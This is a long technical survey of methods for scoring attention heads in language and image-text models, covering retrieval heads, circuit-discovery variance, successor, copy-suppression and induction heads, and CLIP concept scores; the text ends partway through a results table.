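Finding a needle about sandwiches in an unrelated text is an artificial task, so the heads it identifies might not be the ones a model uses on real documents. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three long-document tasks. For each task they used real data and several artificial versions, ranging from rewritten natural text to look-ups in lists of random symbols. They computed retrieval scores for each fine-tuned model on the kind of data it had trained on, and counted every head with a score above zero.

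On MuSiQue, where the model must chain three facts to reach an answer, the Llama model trained on real data had 129 such heads. A model trained on realistic artificial data had 112, and one trained on symbols had 74. The real-data model shared 76% of the 112 heads and 82% of the 74, so the heads from training on artificial data were mostly a subset of those from training on real data. The overlap was weaker on the other two tasks.

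Zhao and colleagues also compared the scores of all heads using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when no head has a nonzero score in both. The similarity between real data and its artificial versions was above 0.66, except for the symbolic versions of two tasks.

Similarity between tasks varied much more. In the Llama model it was 0.84 between two question-answering tasks, but 0.44 between one of them and a task that required citing document numbers. Within the citation task, heads that attended to the document number and heads that attended to the supporting text had a similarity of 0.08. This low similarity may partly come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues scored heads on document numbers by the average share of tokens copied, but on supporting text by activation frequency, which is how often a head retrieved at least one token.

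Even when two models copy with the same heads, those heads may be much less effective in one of them. Zhao and colleagues patched the outputs of heads that appeared on both the real and the artificial list from the model trained on real data into one trained on artificial data. On single-document questions, this raised the symbol-trained Llama model's score from 0.48 to 0.73, while patching random heads raised it only to 0.50. But on one version of MuSiQue, the same kind of patch lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.19.

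### Removing one task's heads and testing another

If the lists of heads found on different tasks have low similarity, each task might have its own retrieval heads. A direct test is to ablate the heads found on one task and measure how much performance drops on other tasks.

Li and colleagues used needle tests to find retrieval heads, then masked them while one of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered questions about long documents. Its score fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on one benchmark and from 71.2% to 8.9% on another. Masking random heads still lowered the scores, but less, to 32.2% and 52.6%. On the needle tests, masking random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads also did less damage than masking the retrieval heads.

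The study found that masking different lists of heads can have much the same effect. Depending on the task, between 60% and 76% of the heads selected on texts of 8,000 tokens were also selected at 128,000 tokens. Yet masking the heads selected on short texts reduced accuracy on the longest texts to 0% for images and 9.1% for text.

Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ran the broadest cross-task test in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026). They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and ran them on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked heads by question-focused attention, ablated the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within each model, ablating one task's heads broadly reduced accuracy on the others.

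This could have been general damage, like that caused by random heads in Li and colleagues' experiment. To check, Anand and colleagues patched the heads' original outputs back in, which restored much or nearly all of the answer's lost log-probability. Patching random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not restore it. The top-ranked heads therefore carried information about the answer in more than one task.

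The three models also agreed more on which tasks were fragile than on which tasks' heads caused the most harm when removed. Anand and colleagues measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one model's results that another model's results account for. Across pairs of models, R² was between 0.18 and 0.59 for how badly each task suffered, but only 0.02 to 0.15 for how much removing each task's heads damaged other tasks, after adjusting for the number of heads removed. A task may collapse because it depends heavily on retrieval in general, regardless of which task was used to choose the heads.

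*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reaches a similar result for heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different word relations found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a component that worked across relations.

A model must copy from earlier text to extract a company's revenue, recall where to eat a sandwich or carry a number into the next line of a maths problem. A head with an activation frequency of 1 on needle tests copies regularly and may do so for any of these tasks.

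## Patching effects prompt by prompt: names, medical notes and reasoning questions

A head that copies from the context in every test may still have little effect on the answer. Patching measures the effect one prompt at a time. Researchers often use it on indirect object identification (IOI), the task behind the sentence about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Each test uses a pair of prompts:

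- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

Changing one name reverses the answer. If patching a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.1, the component's effect on this pair is 0.4. On a pair about Anna and Tom in a restaurant, the same component might have an effect of 0.1 or 0.7, even if we ignore backup heads.

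### The effect as a random variable

Méloux and colleagues write a component's score on one pair as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x with e patched from x′) − Y(x)

where e is the component, x the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt and Y the output metric, here the logit difference. With this sign convention a helpful component has a negative score, so the drop of 0.4 above gives S = −0.4. Researchers usually want the population mean,

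μₑ = E[ S(e, x, x′) ]

which is the average over every pair of this kind. Adding more pairs to the dataset improves the estimate of μₑ, but corrupting the prompts in a different way changes μₑ itself, because x′ is part of the definition.

Méloux and colleagues found a coefficient of variation of about 0.5 in GPT-2 small, using exact scores on IOI and on a task where the model has to produce a year later than the one in the prompt. With that much variation, a component with a mean effect of 0.4 would range from about 0.2 to 0.6 on most prompts.

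Exact scoring takes two runs of the model for every component and every pair, which is too slow for large models. Most researchers therefore use an approximation such as edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP multiplies the difference in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This scores every component at once in a few passes through the model. But EAP assumes that the rate stays constant as the activation moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other, which is often false.

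With EAP, the standard deviation of a score often exceeded its mean. In those cases, at least 16% of the scores would have the wrong sign if they followed a bell curve, compared with about 2% of the exact scores. A consistency score computed from EAP values could therefore make a component look erratic when much of the variation came from the approximation.

To see how this affects the circuits researchers report, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and repeated the whole search on each one. Across GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks, the Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits averaged 0.561, well below the 0.8 they suggest as a minimum.

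That is lower than you would expect from the spread of the scores alone. With 1,000 prompts, even a standard deviation as large as the mean leaves an error of only about 3% in the average. But a circuit keeps only the components above some cut-off, and a tiny change in the averages can push some components above it and others below. In a small circuit, one or two such swaps lower the Jaccard index a lot.

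Some of the unstable circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits found with seven settings had 3 to 12 components and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Because these circuits miss most of the behaviour, the low overlap among them is weak evidence that the behaviour has no stable mechanism.

### From connections to heads

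The components in these experiments are connections (edges) between parts of the model, not heads. One head has many outgoing connections, because its output can feed into later heads, later feed-forward layers and the final prediction. Patching a connection changes the input to one of these, while patching the head changes the input to all of them.

A head's effect can therefore be steadier or less steady than the effects of its connections. Suppose a head's effect is the sum of the effects of four equally strong connections, each with a standard deviation of half its mean. If the four effects vary independently, the head's mean is four times as large as each connection's but its standard deviation is only twice as large, so the coefficient of variation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If they rise and fall together, the coefficient stays at 0.5.

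A head whose connections have opposing effects can look far more erratic than each connection does alone. For example, one connection might have a mean effect of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another a mean of −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their combined effect has a mean of 0.2 and, if they are independent, a standard deviation of 0.64. That gives a coefficient of variation of 3.2, compared with 0.5 for each connection alone. This calculation assumes that the effects add exactly, which they don't in a real model.

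So the figure of 0.5 is not a benchmark for heads, but the same method applies. A researcher can treat a head's effect as a random variable, estimate its mean, resample the prompts and check whether the same heads rank highest. Exact scores also take much less computation for heads. GPT-2 small has only 144 of them, so scoring them all on 100 pairs takes 14,400 patched runs plus the unpatched runs.

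### Resampling, rephrasing and sample-wise variance

A circuit can vary for several reasons, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, try to separate them. (They are a different team from the two that studied retrieval heads.)

*Resampling variance* is how much a circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace part of it to a flaw in EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation.

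Suppose the activation changes by 0.1 in a first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.9 in a second step, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 0.1 in total. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 0.5 by the total activation change of 1.0 and gets 0.5. The replacement, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by that step's change, adds the products and gets 0.1.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each set to search for a circuit. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Better estimation therefore removes some of the instability, but it can't remove the variation in the exact scores, which contain no approximation.

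*Rephrasing variance* is the change when the same task is worded differently. To study it, the researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits in pairs. One task was subject–verb agreement, where "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but barely overlapped across groups. The researchers report that templates also activated different circuits on IOI and the year task, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

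The evidence does not establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. If all the subject–verb templates fall into two groups, the number of circuits might stay small even as the number of templates grows. Both models in this comparison are also small and old, and larger ones might use more of the same components across wordings.

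They tested one possible remedy, using models trained to have very few nonzero weights. In sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may simply have been reusing the same parts for everything.

*Sample-wise variance* is about how well a fixed circuit reproduces the model on individual prompts. Let Q_model be the change in the model's output metric from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and Q_circuit the same change when only the circuit responds to the input. Then

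unfaithfulness = | 1 − Q_circuit / Q_model |

A gap of 0.20 between the model's change in the metric and the circuit's gives an unfaithfulness of 0.25 if the changes are 0.80 and 0.60, but 20 if they are 0.01 and 0.21. One subject–verb prompt reached about 20, although the circuits for most prompts from the same template did well.

Wu and colleagues found that the extreme values came mainly from prompts where Q_model was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where Q_model was large. They consider most of this variance benign because it comes from dividing by a small number.

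### Reading a low score

The two papers disagree most clearly about rewording. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased prompts were the most stable, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799, and suggest that the general mechanism may be fairly robust to changes in wording. Wu and colleagues consider variance from rewording the kind that better methods are least likely to fix.

Both results could be right, because they compare different things. For example, a task might have two templates, one that uses connections 1–10 and another that uses connections 11–20. A search that averages over a mixed dataset finds all 20, and it will find the same 20 in the next mixed dataset. The circuits found in the two datasets then overlap completely, even though the templates share no connections and no single prompt uses the whole circuit.

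The averages from Méloux and colleagues also need some care. They did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so their paraphrasing average leaves out the task on which Wu and colleagues show the sharpest split. Fresh datasets from the same source averaged 0.790, much higher than the 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, even though a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a fresh dataset of the same size. Differences in dataset size might explain the discrepancy, but until someone explains it, the gap between 0.561 and 0.799 is not good evidence that rewording matters less than sampling.

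A head-level comparison is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, using scores based on attention instead of patching. When 400 inputs were split in half, the top-100 lists from the two halves shared between 96 and 99 heads on average. Lists from different types of query shared a median of only about 55. Splitting a prompt set therefore can't show how a ranking would change with a different type of query.

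When a head scores low over a mixed prompt set, it's worth scoring each template separately before calling the head unreliable. If the score came from a gradient approximation, exact patching of that head will show how much of the spread across prompts comes from approximation error.

The conclusion that sample-wise variance is benign applies to a circuit's quality score, not to the effect of an individual head. But Wu and colleagues' explanation suggests one harmless reason why a head's effect might also vary. On prompts where the model's behaviour is stronger, the most important connections contribute disproportionately more, while the minor ones barely change. A head's effect may therefore rise and fall with the strength of the behaviour.

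Suppose the model's logit difference on three prompts is 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0, and removing a head lowers it by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The head accounts for a fifth of the logit difference on every prompt, but the coefficient of variation of its effect is 0.6, which makes it look erratic. Plotting the effect against the logit difference would show the constant proportion, as would dividing the effect by the logit difference on each prompt. However, when the logit difference is near zero, this ratio has the same problem as unfaithfulness.

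### Recurring heads in 100 medical notes

Ranking the heads within each prompt avoids comparing effect sizes between prompts. Saha Roy's study of diagnosis codes includes a large count of how often heads recur in such rankings. Qwen3-14B received a hospital note and a list of 5,651 codes, reasoned in writing and wrote codes such as N18.9 one character at a time. The first letter picks a broad clinical area, so Saha Roy treated it as a separate decision. For each note, a head's score was how much ablating that head lowered, on average, the model's preference for the letters the model had written.

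If each note's top 20 were a random draw from the model's 1,600 heads, a given head would appear in 1.25 of the 100 lists on average. Saha Roy tested every head against this chance level, correcting for the 1,600 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, a head passes if it appears in at least nine lists.

Forty-one heads passed. Two of them, both in layer 39, were in the top 20 for every note, and three others were in the top 20 for 95, 94 and 84 notes. The ten most frequent heads accounted for 839 of the 2,000 top-20 places, or about 42%.

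Comparison with this null model rules out an arbitrary top 20 that changes from note to note, because a head could not plausibly appear on all 100 lists by chance. The top 20 may still include heads with general effects, since the counts use raw effects without subtracting the effects at control positions.

That worry is minor for the leading heads. The rankings at control positions and at real decisions shared none of their top 16 heads and only one of their top 40. The ten strongest heads by raw effect also kept their ranks after the subtraction. Some of the other recurring heads may have general effects.

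The null also assumes that the notes are independent, which was not entirely true. Six of the 100 were second versions of notes already in the set. For speed, Saha Roy ablated only some heads exactly at each decision and used a gradient estimate for the rest. The exact tests always included the 16 heads that had looked most important on the notes processed so far, so results on earlier notes affected which heads were tested exactly on later ones. That would not happen in a random draw. It may have raised some counts slightly, though measuring a head exactly doesn't give it a large effect.

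A bigger limitation is that the prompts for all 100 notes were nearly identical. The list of codes, in the same order each time, took up about 105,000 of a typical prompt's 106,000 tokens. When Saha Roy replaced the full list with a shortlist of about 1,550 codes for the same notes, 31 of the top 40 heads for the first letter stayed the same. But one of the two heads that had appeared in every note's top 20 dropped out of the overall top eight.

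To check whether the overall ranking depended on which patients were included, Saha Roy split the 94 patients in half 200 times and ranked the heads separately in each half. The table gives the median number of heads that the two halves shared with the full list of codes. "Similar codes" refers to the character where a code first differs from a related code the model mentioned earlier.

| Decision | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 40 |
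|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 7 | 14 | 38 |
| Later characters | 8 | 16 | 37 |
| Similar codes | 8 | 16 | 35 |

Two random lists of 40 heads would share one head on average. Sharing 38 gives a Jaccard index of 0.90, far above the average for the circuits of Méloux and colleagues. However, these splits test the ranking by average effect after the control subtraction, so they show that the average is stable but don't show that each note's top 20 is stable.

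Individual notes were less reliable than average effects for choosing heads. Saha Roy copied the outputs of eight heads from one note into another patient's note, at a point where the model had written a different letter. The eight heads with the largest average effects restored 67% of the original preference. Eight heads chosen from the note's own first letters (typically only 19) restored 45%.

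The same experiment shows that recurrence is a poor guide to what a head can do alone. The three top-ranked heads for the first letter appeared in the top 20 for 100, 100 and 95 notes, but copying all three restored only 16% of the preference. Most of the effect came from the next five heads, so a head can recur in nearly every note and still need several others to change the outcome.

A head may also recur for one kind of decision but not another in the same text. One head in layer 30 ranked second for telling similar codes apart but 1,500th for the first letter, so its recurrence rate would depend on which characters the researcher counted.

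### Selecting heads on 32 reasoning questions

The choice of null model matters even more when the prompt set is small. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 336 heads, on 32 short maths problems. They ran each problem twice, once with an example that reasons step by step and once with one that gives only the answer. The model solved 21 problems with reasoning and 10 without.

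They took each head's output at every token of the written reasoning and patched it into the other run just before the model gave its answer. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions towards those of the reasoning run. Then they grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, took the three best heads for each group and merged the lists.

Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so the rankings come from very small differences. Patching the merged set of heads together changed the predictions substantially. Patching in activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the change.

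One way to measure recurrence in lists like these is coverage, the number of different heads that appear on at least one question's list. If each of 32 questions has a list of ten heads, coverage can range from 10, if every list is the same, to 320, if no head repeats. Choosing each list at random from 336 heads would give a coverage of about 208.

Coverage well below that would rule out uniformly random selection, but it would not show which heads appear regularly. A coverage of 103 could mean that seven heads are on every list and 96 others appear once each, or that 103 heads each appear about three times, in which case no head is consistent. A researcher needs the count for each head to distinguish these cases.

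Coverage could also be low because some heads react strongly to any disturbance. A search that keeps finding these heads would look consistent even if they had nothing to do with reasoning. Comparing them with randomly chosen heads doesn't rule this out, because most random heads are not unusually sensitive.

One of Dura and colleagues' controls comes closer. They repeated the selection with random activations in place of the real ones, which favours heads that respond to noise. They then set the selected heads to zero throughout the reasoning and counted correct answers. The searches used two measures, the distance between the two runs' full prediction distributions and the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival.

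| Heads set to zero | Correct, selected by whole distribution | Correct, selected by answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21/32 | 21/32 |
| Selected with real activations | 0/32 | 2/32 |
| Selected with random activations | 4/32 | 9/32 |
| Chosen at random | 12/32 | 12/32 |

The last row shows that losing an arbitrary set of heads does considerable damage. Losing the heads selected with real activations does much more, and the drop from 12 correct answers to none is too large to be due to chance.

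The comparison with noise-selected heads is much closer. On the first measure the difference is four questions, all in the same direction (sign test, p = 0.125). On the second it is seven questions. Sensitivity to noise could therefore explain much of the damage, though perhaps not all of it.

The pattern reversed when the model answered without written reasoning. For heads selected by the first measure, the model solved four of the 32 problems when the heads selected with real activations were removed, and two when those selected with noise were removed.

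## Narrow prompts against ordinary text: successor, copy-suppression and induction heads

Researchers scored the heads in the previous section on prompts chosen for one task. That task rarely comes up in ordinary text, and a head with a perfect score on it may be mostly active on other kinds of text.

### The succession score

Some heads turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one: "1" into "2", "Monday" into "Tuesday", "April" into "May". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They identified them with a succession score, which they calculated from each model's weights without running any prompts. For a token t, they computed

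logits(t) = W_U · W_O · W_V · MLP₀(W_E · t)

W_E gives the token's starting vector, MLP₀ is the model's first feed-forward layer, W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and W_U turns the result into logits. The formula gives what the head would add to the logits if it attended only to t.

A head passes on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. The full test covers numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months and letters. The succession score is the share of these tokens on which the head passes, and a head that passes on more than half counts as a successor head. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next-highest head.

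The test is narrow even for a test of succession. It compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so a head that raised "morning" more than "Tuesday" would still pass. Leaving aside spelling variants, 200 of the 294 tokens are plain numbers, so a head could qualify by incrementing numbers alone. The formula also leaves out the attention pattern, so a head could score 100% without ever attending to a weekday in real text.

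### The same head on ordinary text

To see what the Pythia head does in practice, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. At each position, they mean-ablated the head's direct contribution to the prediction. They then used fixed rules to sort the positions where this increased the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token).

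Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped with acronyms, for instance by promoting "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". Elsewhere it copied an earlier token or promoted a later item in a sequence, such as "third" when it attended to "first". Another 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of the rules. When the researchers used a different replacement output or let later layers respond, succession's share was between 27% and 33%.

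They also tested the converse, whether the model depends on this head when the text requires succession. They collected 64 passages from the Pile in which the next token continued a numbered list, such as a footnote marked 3 after one marked 2. On all 64, this head contributed more to the correct token than any other head did. If the passages are independent, the lower limit of the 95% interval for that rate is about 94%.

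So the head is almost perfectly consistent on numbered lists, yet well under half of its usefulness on ordinary text comes from succession.

### Two conditional frequencies

The two results are consistent once we include the rest of the text. Here are invented counts for a Head G at 10,000 positions in ordinary text. At 100 of these positions, the correct prediction is the next item in a list.

| | Head G active | Head G inactive | Total |
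|---|---|---|---|
| Next item in a list | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Anything else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

"On the task, the head is active" is true at 95 of 100 positions, or 95%. "When the head is active, it is the task" is true at 95 of 293, or 32%. Call the 32% the task share. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(task | active) = P(active | task) × P(task) / P(active) = 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.0293 ≈ 0.32

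A consistency score uses only the top row, so it gives only P(active | task). Head G would score 95% whether it were active at none of the other 9,900 positions or at all of them, but its task share would be 100% in the first case and about 1% in the second.

Control prompts fill in part of the bottom row, but they can overstate a head's task share. Head G is active on only 2% of other text. In a balanced test with 100 list prompts and 100 control prompts, it would be active on about 95 list prompts and 2 control prompts, for an apparent task share of 98%. On ordinary text the share is 32%, because there are 99 other positions for every list position. A researcher needs text in natural proportions to estimate this share.

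The succession results only approximate these two quantities. The 38.2% figure weights each position by how much the head helped there and covers every kind of succession, while the 64 passages contained only numbered lists.

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is called a Negative Name Mover Head because it makes the correct name less likely in the sentences about Mary and John. On those prompts, it seems to hurt the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that it has a more general role.

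In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It also explains the result on the original task. By layer 10 the model is already predicting "Mary", a word from the prompt, so the head suppresses it. The behaviour is not specific to names, and it reduces the model's loss on ordinary text.

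McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect, among those where ablating it raised the loss. They counted a position as copy suppression if three things were true:

- The model's ten most likely next tokens, just before the head, included one already in the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

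All three conditions held at 80% of the sampled positions. This estimates the task share only where the head helps most. Those positions account for half of the head's total reduction in loss, and they exclude text where the head makes predictions worse, as it does on the Mary sentence.

A broader test covered all the text. The researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own logit. They compared predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

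effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_removed is the average divergence from the intact model after mean-ablating the head's whole direct contribution, and D_kept is the divergence when the head's copy suppression is left in place. The share of the effect explained by copy suppression is 1 − D_kept/D_removed, so values of 0.100 for D_removed and 0.023 for D_kept would give 77%. The measured share was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of positions where removing the head mattered most.

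This is much stronger evidence for a single main role than the succession score provides. However, McDougall and colleagues say that they do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a copied token, or by how much. We therefore know a good deal about what the head's activity is for, but less about how reliably it acts when the model is about to repeat a word.

The same behaviour can have opposite effects on one task in different models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models with the Mary-and-John task. Those models already strongly predict both names before the heads act, and the heads suppress the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer. If scored by their share of positive effects, copy-suppression heads would look reliably harmful in GPT-2 small and reliably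 helpful in Pythia.

Heads that favour a fact the model has learned over a false statement in the prompt may need a similar reinterpretation. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), a reproducibility study, suggests that they do this through general copy suppression, which would not require them to detect that the statement is false. The ordinary Name Movers have not yet been examined in this way. Tigges and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had characterised them on the full range of text.

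### Induction on random strings and in poems

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. The usual test repeats a string of random tokens and measures the head's average attention to the earlier "B". Luger and colleagues compute the same average on ordinary text and call it the induction score. It is one of the measures in HeadVis, their interactive tool for examining heads.

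Even on ordinary text, the induction score misses some induction. It counts only exact repeats of a token, and many heads in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 match more loosely. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", a word with the same vowel sound, and copies the line break as the next token. Other heads match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Such matches don't raise the induction score, so a head with a modest score may still perform induction regularly.

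Repeated random strings can also hide differences between heads that score well. Almost every position in the second copy follows a long run of matching tokens, so the test does not show how long a match the head needs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small differ in the length of match they need. The researchers changed long-match examples from ordinary text so that only one token matched. One head's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's stayed at about 0.45.

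### A 98% score that did not settle the head's role

A head can have a near-perfect score and still be hard to describe, as one in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 shows. Luger and colleagues saw that it often attends between places, people and teams, but from "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. They guessed that it attends to the item that does not belong.

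To test the guess, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was foreign. The foreign city got the most attention from the country's name 98% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

The head's weights supported the result. Luger and colleagues compared the query vector for each country with the key vectors for cities, after subtracting the averages. A country's query pointed away from its own cities' keys (a mean cosine similarity of −0.47) and was unrelated to those of foreign cities (0.01). The vectors for a country and its own cities were positively related before the head's matrices transformed them.

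They then returned to ordinary text, where some of the passages that activated the head most had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned places from only one region, so there was no odd one out. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which looks like noise.

The passage was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a", so the later head was still linking a country to something that didn't match it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This higher median fits the rule, but it is so far below 0.87 that the mismatch alone can't explain why "Ivory" attended so strongly.

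Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what this head does with places. The 98% figure is a sound measurement of the head on one sentence pattern, but the head's task share for finding the odd one out is still unknown.

Two other heads had more readable roles. One was the line-width head, which also links the pieces of years and of long words. Its three behaviours formed separate clusters in its queries, keys and outputs, and covered most of the examples. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head linked the year's two pieces strongly only for 1000 to 1986. A prompt set with only years in that range would have given a perfect score without revealing the cut-off.

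Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had labeled the other head as one that finds the correct answer. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. They included sentiment classification tasks and dialogues between two speakers, and in each case the head copied whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, and that answering multiple-choice questions is a small part of it.

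### How many heads have several jobs

Kissane and colleagues tried to answer this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, or features, such that a few of them added together approximately reproduce a layer's output. Many features have a readable meaning, such as "the current sentence is a question". Because each feature's vector has a separate slice for each head in the layer, the researchers could estimate how much of feature i belongs to head k:

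share(i, k) = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

where dᵢₖ is head k's slice of the vector and ‖·‖ is its length. For each head they took the ten features with the largest shares and read examples of text that activated them. In only 14 heads did all ten seem closely related, so they estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

For one head in layer 10, the top features involved copying numbers and completing web addresses. Ablating this head reduced performance on both tasks more than ablating other heads in the layer did.

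The researchers caution that ten features is a small number and that their ranking is imperfect. A head whose ten most salient features agree may have another role that shows up only in lower-ranked features. The 14 are therefore only candidates for heads with a single role, and the 90% could be too low.

The estimated share of heads with several jobs could also be too high, because someone has to judge which features are related. One layer-5 head had ten features that each responded to a different subject. The team counted it as having several jobs, but acknowledged that it might have one general job of tracking context. Luger and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders split a single behaviour such as succession across many features, which could make one job look like several. The survey is good evidence that single-purpose heads are uncommon in GPT-2 small, but the exact percentage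 depends on how broadly one defines a job.

Researchers can measure both conditional frequencies on ordinary text if the behaviour has a precise definition. Kissane and colleagues did so for a single feature, which predicts "board" when a token that came before "board" earlier in the text appears again. They wrote a rule to detect this pattern automatically and found 68 places in a million tokens where the pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. After reading these, they judged that "board" was not a likely next word in any of them. Strong activations almost always coincided with the pattern, while some weak ones did not.

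The same checks would work for a head, but only with a rule that can label every position. Luger and colleagues had no such rule for the head that copies relevant content, which is one reason they are still unsure whether it has only one function.

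## Heads that encode a concept consistently: image-text models and word tasks

Some researchers score an attention head by how consistently its output represents a concept, such as "places" or "opposites", across inputs that present the concept in different ways. This score does not measure how often the head acts or how much the model's answer depends on it.

### Five descriptions of one head

CLIP is a family of models that match images with texts. One part of the model turns an image into a vector, another turns a caption into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. A researcher can therefore compare what an attention head adds to an image's vector with the vectors of possible captions. *Pruning the Paradox* does this for the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models and gives each one a Concept Consistency Score:

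1. An algorithm called TextSpan picks five descriptions for the head. It looks for the text whose direction accounts for most of the variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction and searches again.
2. ChatGPT, guided by five hand-labelled examples, names the concept that the descriptions share.
3. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet each judge whether each description fits the label. A description counts only if all three models accept it.

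The score is the number of descriptions that count:

CCS(h) = Σᵢ [ all three judges accept description i ], for i = 1 to 5

A head labelled "Locations" scores 3 because its descriptions mention Monument Valley, Andorra and Fiji, but also a "majestic animal" and a prairie grouse. A head labelled "People" scores 5, with descriptions such as "a photo of a woman" and "playful siblings". One of the researchers judged 100 descriptions by hand and agreed closely with the language models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8).

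The score depends a lot on the label. Some heads with a perfect score have labels as broad as "Objects" or "Descriptions", which would fit almost anything. Many heads with a score of 0 or 1 have labels such as "Diverse" or "Varied", probably because ChatGPT found nothing in common among the descriptions.

The score also counts descriptions, whereas the earlier scores counted prompts or tokens. Each description summarises the head's output over a whole collection of images, so a score of 5 doesn't measure the number of images on which the head represents the concept. A head that responded strongly to one photo in fifty could score 5 if those photos accounted for most of the variation in its output.

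### Removing the high-scoring heads

To test whether a head's score predicts its importance, the researchers switched off either all the heads that scored 5 or all those that scored 0 or 1, then measured the percentage of images each model classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Some of the results are below.

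| Model | Test | Intact | High scorers off | Low scorers off | Heads off (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 10 / 4 |
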